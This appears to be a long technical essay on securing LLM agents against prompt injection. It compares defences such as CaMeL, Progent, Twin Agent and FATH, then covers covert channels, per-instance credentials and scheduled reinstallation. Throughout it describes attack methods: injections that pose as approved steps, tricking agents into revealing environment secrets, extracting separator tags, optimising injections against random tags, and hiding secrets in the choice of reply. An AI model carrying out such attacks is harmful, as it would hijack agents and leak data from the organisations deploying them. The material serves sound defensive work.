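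The fixed attacks also make CaMeL's policies look less useful than they are, because an attacker who knew the design would write a plausible false account number, which the policies are meant to stop. Garby and colleagues divided the 144 pairs of banking tasks and attacks into two groups. In 97 of them, the attack needed a tool call or file that the user's task would never involve, so separating the two models was generally enough. The policies matter mainly in the other 47. With the policies off and the model MiMo-v2.5, CaMeL resisted the attack in 138 of 141 runs on those pairs. Turning the policies on stopped the remaining three attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks from 34 of 48 to 18.

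Endorsements can recover some of the lost tasks. In Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, the privileged model may endorse data while it writes the program, before the agent has read anything untrusted. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75 percent of the banking tasks. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attempts. In both, the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a fraudulent payment request. One of the two successful attacks in the original CaMeL evaluation used the same task. Garby and colleagues consider this a limit of all information-flow designs, because the agent followed the user's request but relied on a false document.

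### Tests in which the attacks change

AgentDojo's standard attacks are fixed, and fixed attacks made many earlier defences look stronger than they were. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the same could happen with defences that work outside the model, such as CaMeL, FIDES and Progent, which checks each tool call against a policy.

Their experiment was much narrower than that warning, because they tested only Progent, with a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, acting as the agent and writing the policies. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo groups and ran everything three times. Progent reduced the average success rate of the standard attack from 25.8 to 4.2 percent. The researchers then wrote an injection that presented the harmful action as a necessary, already approved step, hoping that the model would add it to the policy. It succeeded only 2.6 percent of the time.

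Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that the milder wording may have failed because it was less persuasive to the agent itself. The low rate could therefore reflect a weak attack more than a strong defence. They work for a security company, and the study has not been peer reviewed. The defence also reduced the share of tasks completed under the standard attack from 45.2 to 27.1 percent, and each task took about 15 times as many model calls.

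*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test of ten defences, including CaMeL, on five main models. A language model rewrites an injection up to six times, using only the number of successes as feedback, and isn't told which defence it is attacking. On GPT-4o-mini, rewriting raised the success rate against PIGuard, a classifier that looks for injections, from zero to 28.0 percent. Progent limited the attack's success rate to 7.7 percent. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also caused the largest loss of completed tasks on four of the five models.

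Six attempts at rewriting is a far smaller search than those that broke the earlier defences. But rewording alone shouldn't work against CaMeL if its policies are correct, because the interpreter checks where a value came from, not how persuasive the text was. A more informative test, which Narisetty and colleagues propose as their next study, would give the attacker the policies and reward it for causing harm that they allow.

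Ma and colleagues also found that the user's request affects the risk. They sorted requests by how much each one leaves for outside text to determine. "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street" leaves nothing open, "pay the bill in this file" leaves the details open, and "do everything on my to-do list" leaves the actions themselves open. Against an unprotected GPT-4o-mini agent, the standard attack succeeded 87.5 percent of the time on requests that left the actions open, compared with 63.9 and 43.3 percent on the other two kinds. Progent and two similar systems kept the rate at or below 11 percent for all three. For many of the requests that left the actions open, Progent and one of the others allowed only tools that read data, which also prevents the agent from doing the tasks on a list that contains no attack.

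### Short hints instead of sealed variables

Hu and colleagues' system, Twin Agent, gives up the strict separation to keep the agent more useful. An Explore Agent that can't take privileged actions reads the untrusted text, and a Safe Agent takes the actions without reading the text. At each step, the Explore Agent looks at what the Safe Agent has done so far and may send it a hint of at most 100 or 200 characters, depending on the task. A detector blocks hints that look like injections.

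The design assumes that injections against current models have to be long. An attacker would need a text that fits within the length limit, gets past the detector and still hijacks the Safe Agent.

On AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Twin Agent completed 62.9 percent of the tasks, about as many as an ordinary agent and twice as many as CaMeL. The standard attack succeeded 0.1 percent of the time. But on Slack tasks, the completion rate fell from 90.5 to 66.7 percent.

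Hu and colleagues also tested software repair on 232 tasks, with injections hidden in the bug reports.

| Agent, with GPT-5.2 | Bugs fixed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Two agents with no communication | 0% | 0% |
| Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0% |

The second row is an extreme comparison, because an agent that knows nothing about the bug report can hardly fix the bug. The third row is more impressive, although its attacks were static. When Hu and colleagues optimised the hints in advance and used an injection to make the Explore Agent copy them, the attack succeeded in 11 of the 232 tasks (4.7 percent). They reran those 11 tasks five times each, and none of the 55 runs ended in a harmful action. Success therefore seems to depend partly on chance, so an attacker who can try many times could eventually succeed.

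Hu and colleagues say that Twin Agent has no formal guarantee. A 100-character limit may keep out a long argument, but a false account number would easily fit within it.

### Whether a general-purpose agent can be secured this way

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as the agents and their defences rely on current language models, so they recommend building agents for narrower jobs. They tested the idea on ten designs, from a booking assistant to a software engineering agent.

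Willison is more hopeful about CaMeL, which he calls the first credible defence he has seen that doesn't just add more AI. He hopes that good default policies and a clear interface could eventually make general assistants secure. But he worries about policies that users have to write themselves, and that users who are asked too many questions will approve everything.

The hardest cases are tasks in which the agent's actions have to depend on untrusted text. Narisetty and colleagues give the example "read this email and, if it's a meeting request, add it to my calendar". They say that nobody has a principled account of which such tasks an agent can do securely. By Costa and colleagues' count, tasks of this kind make up about 44 percent of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43 percent of its Slack tasks, but 5 percent of its workspace tasks.

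FIDES handles the calendar example with a yes-or-no question, Randori could handle it with an endorsement, and Twin Agent would send a hint. All three let the email influence the outcome, but to different degrees. The user can call the result secure only by accepting that a stranger can put a false meeting in the calendar.

Part of the disagreement is about how much stronger models will help. They will probably complete the tasks that agents now fail because they write poor programs or confuse their variables. FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, compared with 41 percent with GPT-4o. But Costa and colleagues inspected the GPT-4o failures and found that most were tasks the policies were supposed to block, such as reading a file and making whatever payment it specified. A better model can't make those tasks safe, because the policy would have to allow the same action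 for an honest file and refuse it for a forged one.

CaMeL's policies, like Progent's, don't suit agents that operate a screen, because clicks have no named arguments to check. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the dual-model pattern to these agents but doesn't use security policies. Instead, it limits how the agent may call the quarantined model and adds redundant checks, which don't guarantee protection for data flow.

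So far, the evidence favours Beurer-Kellner and colleagues on agents that must follow whatever instructions they find. It is more encouraging for agents whose actions can be worked out from the user's request, such as the invoice agent, which takes the same steps in every task. A programmer could write, correct and test the four-line program once, and the company wouldn't need a privileged model.

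### Leaks through permitted outputs

Even a fixed program has to send something to the outside world, and an attacker may be able to hide information in it. Lampson called this the confinement problem in 1973. For example, a customer gives confidential data to a service program, which then sends a bill to the program's owner. The owner is allowed to see the bill but not the data. If the program calculates the bill, it can encode some of the data in the exact amount for the owner to decode. Lampson recommended removing such hidden channels where possible and otherwise reducing how much they can carry.

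If a program can choose among *k* permitted outputs, each output carries at most log₂ *k* bits of information, and *n* outputs carry at most *n* log₂ *k*. For example, an invoice agent that can send a supplier one of eight standard replies can leak up to three bits per email, not counting other signals such as the time of sending.

Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that limiting the number of bits a learned agent can leak doesn't limit the harm. An ordinary program won't necessarily leak the most damaging part of a record first, but a capable agent can pick out the most important fact, such as whether a person is likely to default on a loan, and use the whole channel to send it. He assumes that the sender and receiver share enough knowledge to settle on the same fact without discussing it. An attacker who uses prompt injection needs less shared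 knowledge, because the injected text can tell the agent which question to answer and how to encode the answer.

Suppose the notes on a supplier record that it is the company's only source for a part. An injection in the supplier's invoice could instruct the quarantined model to classify the email as a payment query if the notes contain this fact, and as a delivery query otherwise. The program then sends one of two harmless replies to the supplier's registered address. Neither reply contains anything confidential, but receiving the payment reply lets the supplier know that it can raise its prices. FIDES isn't guaranteed to prevent this, because the secret affects only the choice of reply. A system that tracks indirect flows could block both replies, but it would also block them for honest suppliers.

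The company can remove this channel by withholding confidential notes from the model that classifies suppliers' emails. Ordinary code could also choose the reply from the payment's status alone. This follows Lampson's approach, in which the customer could calculate the bill and the owner could only accept or reject it.

A short answer from the quarantined model can do as much harm as a long one. If the program asks whether an invoice matches the delivery record, the one-bit answer is too short to carry an injection. But a false "yes" releases the whole payment, so the company still needs its payment limits.

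## Separate secrets for each running copy of an agent

A payments system can enforce a limit on each instance only if it can tell the instances apart. If all 200 instances of the invoice agent log in with the same key, their requests appear to come from a single client.

Designers give each instance of an agent its own secrets to contain leaks and to make the instance less predictable to attackers. For containment, each instance gets its own identity and short-lived credentials, so a leaked credential exposes only that instance, and the company can trace the leak and revoke the credential without stopping the others. For unpredictability, each instance's prompt contains a random value that the attacker doesn't know, so an injection prepared on a stolen copy of the model might fail on the real instance. Containment works with ordinary security tools, but unpredictability has a much weaker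 record because most proposals rely on the model to check the random value.

### One shared key or 200 separate ones

AWS's *Design principles* recommends giving each agent its own identity, with credentials limited to a session, to restrict what an attacker can reach through one compromised session. The table shows the difference this makes if a payments system key leaks. The lifetimes and amounts are invented. The company intends to let each instance pay out at most $50,000 a day.

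| After a leak | One shared key, valid for a year | 200 separate keys, each valid for an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the thief can impersonate | Any instance | One instance |
| What the thief can pay out | Up to $10 million a day, because the system can enforce only the total | Up to $50,000 before the key expires |
| What the log shows | A request from the invoice agent | A request from instance 37 |
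| What revoking the key does | Stops all 200 instances until they have a new key | Stops instance 37 |
| How long the thief has if nobody notices | Up to a year | Up to an hour |

Once the log points to instance 37, the company can look up which emails that instance read before the leak. With a shared key, it would have to search the emails read by all 200 instances.

Separate keys help much less if one email hijacks all 200 instances, because the attacker can then use every key through the instance that holds it. The system therefore still needs the limits for each supplier and for all instances together.

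### Issue, use, expiry and revocation

Companies already run systems that give each program its own identity, and SPIFFE is an open standard for such systems. With one in place, instance 37's credential might go through these steps.

1. The harness starts the instance. An identity service checks what the operating system reports about the new process, such as which program it runs, against a list of registered programs. It then issues a certificate in the instance's name, valid for an hour. The instance needs no password to get this first credential, so there is no password to steal.
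2. The instance signs each request with a private key that matches the certificate. The payments system checks the signature before it does anything else.
3. Shortly before the hour is up, the instance requests a new certificate. The old one expires whether or not anyone has noticed a theft.
4. If the company suspects instance 37, it removes the instance from the list, so the service won't renew the certificate. To cut the instance off before the hour ends, the company also tells the payments system to refuse that name.

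*Names Are Not Objects* (2026) describes a similar signature check for coding agents. Each agent's identifier derives from its public key, so no agent can claim another's identifier without the matching private key. Every request includes the time and a nonce, a random 128-bit number that the agent uses only once. A broker between the agents and their tools checks the signature and refuses requests that are more than 30 seconds old or reuse a nonce, so an attacker who records a valid request can't send it again. The request also has a field for the agent's reason, which the broker logs and shows to human reviewers but ignores when deciding whether to allow the request. This is sensible because a hijacked agent can give any reason.

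Identity systems often give every copy of a program the same name. That works for a web server, but the invoice agent's 200 instances would share one identity, so the company has to register each instance separately. It also has to run each one in its own process or sandbox, because the operating system can't distinguish between conversations within the same process.

Expiry limits the use of a stolen credential: a thief who copies an hour-long credential at a random moment can use it for half an hour on average. A hijacked instance, however, can keep renewing its credential until somebody stops it, so a limit on use also helps. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) proposes a session token that contains a quota, an expiry time, the agent's identity, the most the agent may ever do, and the user's exact request. The system records the request before the agent reads any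 outside text, and the agent can't change it afterwards. For the invoice agent, a quota of one payment per email would be enough.

### Keeping the credential away from the model

Short lifetimes matter less if the agent never holds the credential. NVIDIA's red team found tokens in many places that agents could read, including code repositories, command histories and environment variables, which are settings that a program receives when it starts. Programmers often put secrets in environment variables to keep them off the disk. This is reasonable when only the company's own code runs in that environment, but an agent that can run commands can print them. To get secrets through the chat, the testers gave the agent a series of ordinary-looking tasks that produced errors, then pretended to discover that the secrets were the cause.

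NVIDIA therefore recommends starting a sandbox with few or no credentials and adding only those the current task requires, ideally through a broker that the agent can't access directly. Docker's *Credentials* documents a proxy that does this for web requests. If the invoice agent used one, an order lookup would work like this:

1. The model outputs the lookup. The software in the sandbox sends the request to the order database with a placeholder where the key should be.
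2. The proxy, which runs outside the sandbox, recognises the destination and finds the matching key. It overwrites the placeholder and forwards the request.
3. The database returns the order record, which the harness adds to the context.

If an injection gets the model to reveal everything in its context, the attacker now gets only a placeholder for the key. The attacker can still use the real key through the hijacked instance, but can't take it elsewhere or keep using it after the company stops the instance. Every use of the key also passes through a proxy, where the company can log it.

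The proxy also introduces risks. It is a deputy in Hardy's sense, because it adds the company's authority to requests that an attacker may have written. If it adds the key to every request to the payments server, a hijacked instance has all the permissions of that key. The proxy therefore has to identify the instance and apply the rules on tool calls, or pass the request to something that does. With a careless destination rule, the proxy could even send the key to a server the attacker controls. The proxy also has to decrypt an encrypted request to overwrite part of it, so it has access to the agent's traffic as well as the keys. An attacker who takes over the proxy gets everything that the 200 separate identities were meant to keep apart.

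### Randomised code as a precedent

People used secrets to make injected instructions fail before language models existed. In *Countering Code-Injection Attacks With Instruction-Set Randomization*, Kc, Keromytis and Prevelakis (2003) gave each running program its own random "language". An attacker who didn't know the language could still insert code, but the machine couldn't run it.

Kc and colleagues built one version for machine code and another for the programming language Perl. In the Perl version, a tool appends a random nine-digit number to every keyword, operator and function call in a program, so `foreach` might become `foreach123456789`. A modified interpreter, the software that runs the program, recognises only words with the correct number. An attacker who inserts an ordinary `foreach` causes an error, and has a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing the number. They proposed the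 same protection for SQL, with a proxy that would check the numbers and remove them before passing the query to the database.

They also listed several weaknesses:

- An attacker with a copy of the randomised program could work out the key, so they aimed the method at remote attackers.
- Error messages could reveal the tag.
- A failed attack would usually crash the program, so attackers could still disrupt the service.
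- The method would not stop an attacker who changed only the program's data.

Sovarel, Evans and Paul (2005) showed in *Where's the FEEB?* that remote attackers could also recover enough of the key to infect a protected server in about six minutes. According to *Execution Integrity with In-Place Encryption*, the method later became less appealing, partly because other protections made injected code less useful to attackers, and partly because attackers increasingly reused code already in the program, which is encoded with the right key.

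Both ways around the method have counterparts in attacks on the invoice agent. A false account number changes only data, and an injection that misuses the payment tool reuses something the agent already has. But the method would have one advantage for a company whose model has been stolen. The harness can create a new tag for each request, so the thief can't learn the tag from the weights.

Untagged instructions still affect a language model's output, even if the prompt tells the model to ignore them, whereas the Perl interpreter can't run a word without the tag.

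### Secret tags checked by the model

*FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is one of the more elaborate attempts to use secret tags in prompts. It generates five new tags for every request with HMAC, a function that combines a message with a secret key to produce a code that nobody can predict without the key. Two tags mark the user's instruction and the outside text. The other three mark parts of the model's answer: its reasoning, its response to the user, and its response to any other instructions. The prompt includes instructions for the model to sort its answer into these parts, and ordinary code then extracts only the response to the user.

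The last step depends partly on the model, which decides what text to put inside the tag. The software checks only that the tag is correct.

Weng, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization*, exploited this on newer models. Their injections led the model to put the attacker's answer in the trusted part and add the secret tag itself, so the injections didn't need to contain the tag. The model sometimes did this after it had identified the injection.

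A simpler defence puts random separators around the untrusted text and tells the model where that text begins and ends. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) picks the separators from a fixed set. Dorzhiev and Liu (2026), in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, generate a new 96-bit pair of separators for every request. The table gives the results of the most informative attacks on both defences.

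| Defence and model | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| FATH, Llama 3 8B | Wang and colleagues' adaptive attack | 26–34% |
| FATH, GPT-3.5 | The same | 0% |
| FATH, GPT-5-Chat | Weng and colleagues' two attacks, question answering | 33% and 54% |
| FATH, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | The same | 22% and 49% |
| New separators, Llama 3.3 70B | One fixed text | 38% |
| New separators, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | The same text | 38% |

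The zero for GPT-3.5 in the second row would have been a misleading forecast for later models. Weng and colleagues had a reason to show FATH at its worst, since they were proposing a competing system, and their attacks did not always work so well. The first attack succeeded only 5 percent of the time on GPT-5-Chat when the goal was to insert a web address. But a company needs to know whether an attacker can find any attack that works, and Weng and colleagues found one for question answering.

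Random separators do provide some protection. On Llama 3.3, the text in the table succeeded 88 percent of the time with separators from the fixed set, and random ones cut that rate by more than half. The success rate of an attack that splits its instruction into pieces fell from 87 to 13 percent, although each figure comes from only 30 runs. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the success rates with the two kinds of separator were 45 and 38 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

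Wang and colleagues tested FATH on GPT-3.5 with different parts removed. The adaptive attack succeeded 6 to 18 percent of the time when they removed the secret tags but kept the instructions for sorting answers, and 34 to 56 percent of the time when they removed the instructions but kept the tags. Most of the protection therefore came from the model following instructions, which is the behaviour an injection tries to redirect. FATH also made ordinary answers worse. On Llama 3, the average rating another model gave them fell from 8.3 to 6.7 out of 10.

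### Ways around a tag that nobody can guess

An attacker who makes *q* guesses at a random tag of *t* bits succeeds with probability at most *q*/2^*t*. For a 128-bit tag and a trillion guesses, that is about 3 in 10^27. But if *b* is the probability that the model obeys an injection without the tag, the attacker's chance of success is at least *b*, however long the tag is. In Dorzhiev and Liu's test, the chance of guessing a separator was negligible and *b* was 38 percent.

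The attacker may also get the model to reveal the tag. One of Dorzhiev and Liu's test texts included a request to repeat the separator, and the model did so in all 30 runs. *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (2026) explains that randomising separators doesn't prevent disclosure if the model treats a request to encode or reformat its instructions as a legitimate task.

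Changing the tag with each request makes a leaked tag much less useful. *Robustness via Referencing* (2025) found that its fixed tags could fail once an attacker knew them, and switched to new tags that wouldn't match previously leaked ones. But an agent may process many documents during one task. If the tag stays the same throughout, a web page could get the agent to send it to the attacker's server, which could then include it in the next page. The harness can prevent this by changing the tag each time it calls the model. An agent with no connection to the attacker can't leak the tag this way.

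Someone with stolen weights has another option, which is to look for an injection that works whatever the tag is. If *r* is the random tag and *x* is the injected text, the attacker looks for the *x* that maximises

average over *r* of Pr(the model obeys *x* | the context contains *r*).

The thief doesn't know the real *r*, but can generate random tags and test *x* with each one on the private copy. Yang and colleagues used a similar search to find a string that worked on most unseen prompts. Those prompts differed in their tasks, while a new tag changes only a few tokens, so I don't expect a random tag alone to stop such a search.

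Wang and colleagues tried this kind of attack against FATH on Llama 3, using the model's gradients to optimise a string over five sets of tags. The attack never succeeded against FATH, but it succeeded 70 percent of the time without a defence. This is some evidence in FATH's favour, but the test used only one attack method, one injected command and those five sets of tags.

*RAISED* (2026), a study of a different defence, shows how to treat a null result like this. The study ran PISmith, the attack generator that He and colleagues also used, against several protected models. In most cases the generator never received a reward, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper does not count these runs as evidence of robustness, because the search may simply have been weak. A better test of FATH would use many more tags and start from the hand-written attacks that already work.

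### The same secret checked by ordinary software

A check in ordinary software has no equivalent of *b*, because the software computes whether the signature matches the message and the key, and the attacker's wording can't make a wrong signature pass. Unless the code has a bug or somebody steals the key, the attacker has to forge a signature, which is about as likely to succeed as guessing a 128-bit tag. Stealing the model's weights doesn't help, because the key was never in the weights or the context.

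*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) tested both kinds of protection on the same system. The defence inside the model stopped 94 percent of a fixed set of injections and somewhat fewer when another model adapted the attacks. The boundary outside the model, which determines whether an action is authorised, stopped all 12 attempts to get past it. That result is weak evidence because it is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 22 percent. The paper's proof that the boundary holds whatever the model outputs is better evidence.

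Weng and colleagues sorted 30 earlier defences in a similar way. They count 24 as statistical, meaning that an unfamiliar input could fool them. The other six, including CaMeL, FIDES and Progent, are deterministic and restrict what the agent can do rather than what the model reads or writes.

A valid signature identifies the sender but doesn't show that anyone wanted the request. If an injection hijacks instance 37, the instance signs the fraudulent payment with its own key, and the signature is genuine. Some systems therefore also sign the instructions:

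- *aiAuthZ* (2026) signs each user message, and a gateway on another machine allows tool calls only for a limited time after a valid message. This stops an agent from acting when no user has asked for anything, but an injection that arrives during a real task falls within the permitted time. The invoice agent has no such user, because emails start its work.
- *A2AS* (2025) marks prompts in the context with hashes, short codes computed from their content, so that software can reject an altered prompt before the model reads it. The model still reads the supplier's email, which nobody altered on the way.
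- *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) has the agent sign the instructions it derives from a user's request. A hijacked agent can sign malicious ones too, so the protection comes from an additional rule that derived instructions may add restrictions but never remove them.

Weng and colleagues' own system goes further by having an employee approve the steps before the agent reads anything. In their example, an agent prepares a quarterly report by retrieving three kinds of financial record, writing a draft, waiting for a human review, and sending the approved version to two named recipients. The employee signs the whole sequence, and a hash links each step to the next. Ordinary software releases one step at a time and refuses any tool call that doesn't match that step.

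The links between the steps are necessary. When the researchers checked only the first signature, the system also ran sequences with reordered, altered or added steps. Checking everything took less than 1.2 milliseconds, but under attack the agent took about 18 times as long to finish, because it kept proposing forbidden calls and planning again. The full system reduced the success rate of attacks to nearly zero. It works only if the company knows the steps in advance, and the researchers exclude agents that explore freely.

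The invoice agent does know its steps, so the company could use a simple version for payments:

1. The instance looks up an order. Ordinary code checks that the order is open and belongs to the supplier who sent the email.
2. The same code signs a record with the order number, the account on file, the unpaid balance, the name "instance 37", a nonce, and an expiry time ten minutes away.
3. The instance attaches this record to its payment draft and signs the draft with its own key.
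4. The payments system checks both signatures, the expiry time and the nonce. It also checks that the account matches the record and that the amount is within the balance.

The signed record can safely pass through the model's context. If an injection gets the model to reveal it, the attacker learns some details of the order but can't change the account number without invalidating the signature. The record is also useless without instance 37's private key, which never enters the context.

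## Scheduled reinstallation from a clean image

A hijacked instance can keep working for its attacker even if its credentials are short-lived, because it can renew them, and the company may never notice anything wrong. With scheduled reinstallation, the company destroys every instance at set intervals, whether or not anyone suspects an attack, and rebuilds it from a clean image, which is a verified, stored copy of the software, settings and weights.

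### What a rebuild replaces

Several cheaper measures resemble a reinstallation but leave the attacker more to hold on to.

| Measure | What it replaces | What can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the session | The context | Files, installed packages, settings, credentials |
| Restarting the machine | The context and all running programs | Everything on the disk |
| Patching | The software with a known flaw | Changes the attacker made before the patch |
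| Rolling back to a snapshot | The disk, as it was at an earlier time | Anything the attacker planted before that time, and credentials they copied |
| Reinstalling from a clean image | Everything on the instance, including its credentials | Data stored elsewhere, and any fault in the image |

Van Dijk, Juels and colleagues point out in *FlipIt* (2013) that reinstalling a machine's software removes an attacker who got in through a flaw the defender doesn't know about, while patching doesn't. However, a reinstalled machine has the same flaws as its image, so if the company never patches the image, the attacker can get back in the same way after each reinstallation.

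For the invoice agent, a rebuild has to replace:

- the context, which may contain hostile text;
- the working files, including everything the PDF converter produced;
- installed packages, which an attacker may have changed or added;
- the harness's settings, such as the list of commands that run without approval;
- the instance's credentials and other secrets;
- the weights, if the instance runs on a local copy.

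An attacker needs only one of these to survive. In the attack on Amp, for example, replacing everything except the settings file would have left the attacker's commands in place.

### The rebuild sequence

A scheduled rebuild of instance 37 could go as follows.

1. Stop. A timer outside the instance starts the rebuild, because a hijacked instance could postpone its own. The harness sends the instance no more emails, gives it a few minutes to finish the current one, and shuts it down.
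2. Revoke. The identity service cancels the instance's certificate. The payments system holds any drafts that the instance signed but that haven't gone out yet, and checks them again.
3. Rebuild. Software outside the instance verifies the image and copies it to an empty disk.
4. Issue new secrets. The instance gets a new key and certificate, and the harness generates new random values for its prompts.
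5. Readmit. The instance processes a test invoice with a known correct result, and the harness then starts sending it real emails.

If the company issued the new secrets before it shut down the old instance, the attacker could copy them too.

The company signs a hash of the clean image with a key that no agent can reach. Before each rebuild, trusted software recomputes the hash and checks the signature. The old instance can't be trusted to do this check because, if hijacked, it could falsely report that the image passed.

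A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the image since the company signed it, but the image may have been infected before that. The company should therefore build its images from known sources on a machine that never processes suppliers' emails. Copying a working instance would be more convenient, but the copy would include anything an attacker had planted there.

### Attackers who move from machine to machine

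The theory behind scheduled reinstallation comes from research on distributed systems. *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991) describes an attacker who can control only a limited share of a network's computers at any moment but can move between them, and may eventually have controlled every one. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker could control only a limited share of the computers over the system's whole life.

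In Ostrovsky and Yung's model, an infected computer recovers by erasing its working memory, loading fresh software from read-only memory and starting with new random numbers. An attacker who knew the old random numbers could otherwise predict everything the computer did next. Computers also have to recover at least as fast as the attacker infects others. Ostrovsky and Yung consider the situation hopeless if they don't, because the attacker eventually controls the whole network.

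A simple calculation shows what this means for the invoice agent. Suppose each hijacked instance hijacks *b* others per day, and the company rebuilds every instance once every *T* days, at staggered times. A newly hijacked instance has *T*/2 days left on average, so it hijacks about *bT*/2 others before its rebuild. The attack spreads if this number is above one and dies out if it is below one. If *b* is four, then with daily rebuilds each hijacked instance passes the attack on to two others. With rebuilds every six hours, it passes the attack on to only half an instance on average. (This assumes that the hostile text doesn't survive in saved notes.)

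Some secrets, such as the key that signs the images, can't change with every rebuild because every machine that verifies an image relies on that key. *Proactive secret sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) shows how to protect such a secret by splitting it into shares on several machines and regularly renewing the shares without changing the secret.

When recovering a secret requires two shares, the method hides the secret on a straight line. Suppose the secret is 20 and the line is 20 + 3*x*. Machine 1 stores the line's value at *x* = 1, which is 23, and machine 2 stores its value at *x* = 2, which is 26. Anyone with both values can draw the line and read off the secret at *x* = 0. To renew the shares, the machines add a random line that is zero at *x* = 0, such as 5*x*. The shares become 28 and 36, but the secret is still 20. A thief who took 23 from machine 1 last week and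 takes 36 from machine 2 this week would calculate the secret as 10.

The real scheme uses polynomials and arithmetic modulo a large prime, so that someone with fewer shares than required learns nothing about the secret. It also lets the machines produce the random polynomial together without any of them learning the secret. Each machine must erase its old share, or the renewal achieves nothing. Herzberg and colleagues give the example of a secret that must last five years. With weekly renewal, an attacker has one week instead of five years to break into enough machines.

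A model's weights are also a secret that the owner can't easily change. A company could split a backup of them into shares, but a server normally has to assemble the weights to run the model, and an intruder could copy them from that server.

### A system that recovers on a timer

*Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* (Castro and Liskov, 2000) describes a working file service that regularly recovers from attacks. Several machines, called replicas, hold the same data and process every request. With four replicas, the service tolerates one that an attacker controls, and a client accepts an answer once two replicas agree on it. An attacker may take over any number of replicas during the service's life, and the service stays correct as long as the attacker controls fewer than a third of them within any short period.

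Castro and Liskov recover replicas on a schedule because a hijacked replica can behave normally until the attacker controls enough of the others. A hardware timer interrupts the replica and starts a small program in read-only memory, which saves the replica's data and restarts the machine from a write-protected disk. The replica then replaces its keys, compares its data with the other replicas' data, and fetches correct copies of anything damaged or out of date. The others also replace the keys they share with it and reject messages that use the old ones, since the attacker may have prepared messages with those keys in advance.

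Replicas take turns recovering, and each keeps processing requests while it recovers. Most are healthy when their turn comes, so taking them out of service could do more harm than an attack. In the experiments, an attacker would have had between 2 and 10 minutes to compromise a third of the replicas, and recovery had little effect on response times.

The invoice agent can use the timer, the new keys and the staggered schedule, but voting would protect it much less. Castro and Liskov require every healthy replica to give the same answer to the same request, and language models often don't. The instances also share their weights, so an email that makes one of them report a false account number may well do the same to the other three. A replica can repair its data by comparing it with other copies, but an instance's context usually has no other copy, so the company has to throw it away.

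### How much hijacked time a schedule removes

Suppose hijackings arrive at random at an average rate *r*, and each lasts until the next rebuild. The company rebuilds the instance every *T* days. The probability that the instance is hijacked *t* days after a rebuild is 1 − e^(−*rt*), because that is the chance of at least one hijacking in *t* days. Averaging this over the whole interval from 0 to *T* gives the share of time the instance is hijacked:

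1 − (1 − e^(−*rT*)) / (*rT*).

When *rT* is small, this is about *rT*/2, so halving the interval roughly halves the time an instance spends hijacked. The table assumes that, on average, each of the 200 instances faces one hijacking attempt every 30 days that would succeed.

| Time between rebuilds | Hijacked share of time | Instances hijacked at any moment | Hijackings per instance in 30 days | Average length of a hijacking |
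|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 37% | 74 | 0.63 | 17 days |
| 7 days | 11% | 22 | 0.89 | 3.6 days |
| 1 day | 1.6% | 3.3 | 0.98 | 12 hours |
| 1 hour | 0.07% | 0.14 | 1.00 | 30 minutes |

Frequent rebuilds make hijackings much shorter but don't prevent them. They even slightly increase the number of hijackings, because an attack on an already hijacked instance changes nothing, while a rebuilt instance can be hijacked again.

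The third column gives long-run averages, which could mislead a company whose instances share a weakness. A company that spreads the daily rebuilds of 200 instances evenly rebuilds one about every seven minutes. If a single email hijacked all 200 at noon, 100 would still be hijacked at midnight.

### When the attacker can plan too

Real attackers choose when to act. The game FlipIt models this as a contest between an attacker and a defender over one resource, such as a server. Either player can take control at any time by making a move, which carries a fixed penalty, and neither knows who is in control until they move. A player's score is the share of time they are in control, minus their average penalty per unit of time.

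In the simplest version, both players move at regular intervals from a random starting point. If the defender moves at rate *d* and the attacker at rate *a*, and the defender is at least as fast, the attacker controls the resource for a share of the time equal to

*a* / (2*d*).

The attacker moves in a fraction *a*/*d* of the intervals between the defender's moves, on average halfway through. An attacker who moves once every 30 days therefore controls the instance 50 percent of the time with monthly rebuilds, 12 percent with weekly ones and 1.7 percent with daily ones. The monthly figure is higher than in the table because this attacker never fails and never attacks an instance they already control.

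Frequent rebuilds can also discourage attacks altogether. Suppose a takeover is worth the attacker's resources only if it gives them more than 12 hours of control. If the defender rebuilds more than once a day, an attacker who doesn't know the schedule gets less than 12 hours per takeover on average and is better off giving up. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore recommend rebuilding as often, and with as few resources, as possible, and they expected virtual machines to help.

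The result depends on the cost of a takeover relative to the cost of a rebuild, with each cost expressed as the amount of time in control that is worth the same to that player. At equilibrium, neither player can gain by moving more or less often, and the player with the lower cost is in control most of the time. If a rebuild costs a tenth as much as a takeover, the attacker has control 5 percent of the time, and if a takeover costs a tenth as much as a rebuild, the defender has control 5 percent of the time.

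This is a problem for the invoice agent, because an email costs almost nothing to send and an attacker can reuse an injection that works. Rebuilds alone are unlikely to make such an attacker give up. The company also has to make hijackings rarer, for example by using a more robust model, and less valuable to the attacker, by setting strict payment rules.

An attacker who learns a regular schedule can also strike right after each rebuild and stay in control most of the time. Van Dijk and colleagues show that the defender can prevent this by choosing the time between rebuilds at random from an exponential distribution. Knowing when the last rebuild took place then doesn't help the attacker predict the next one.

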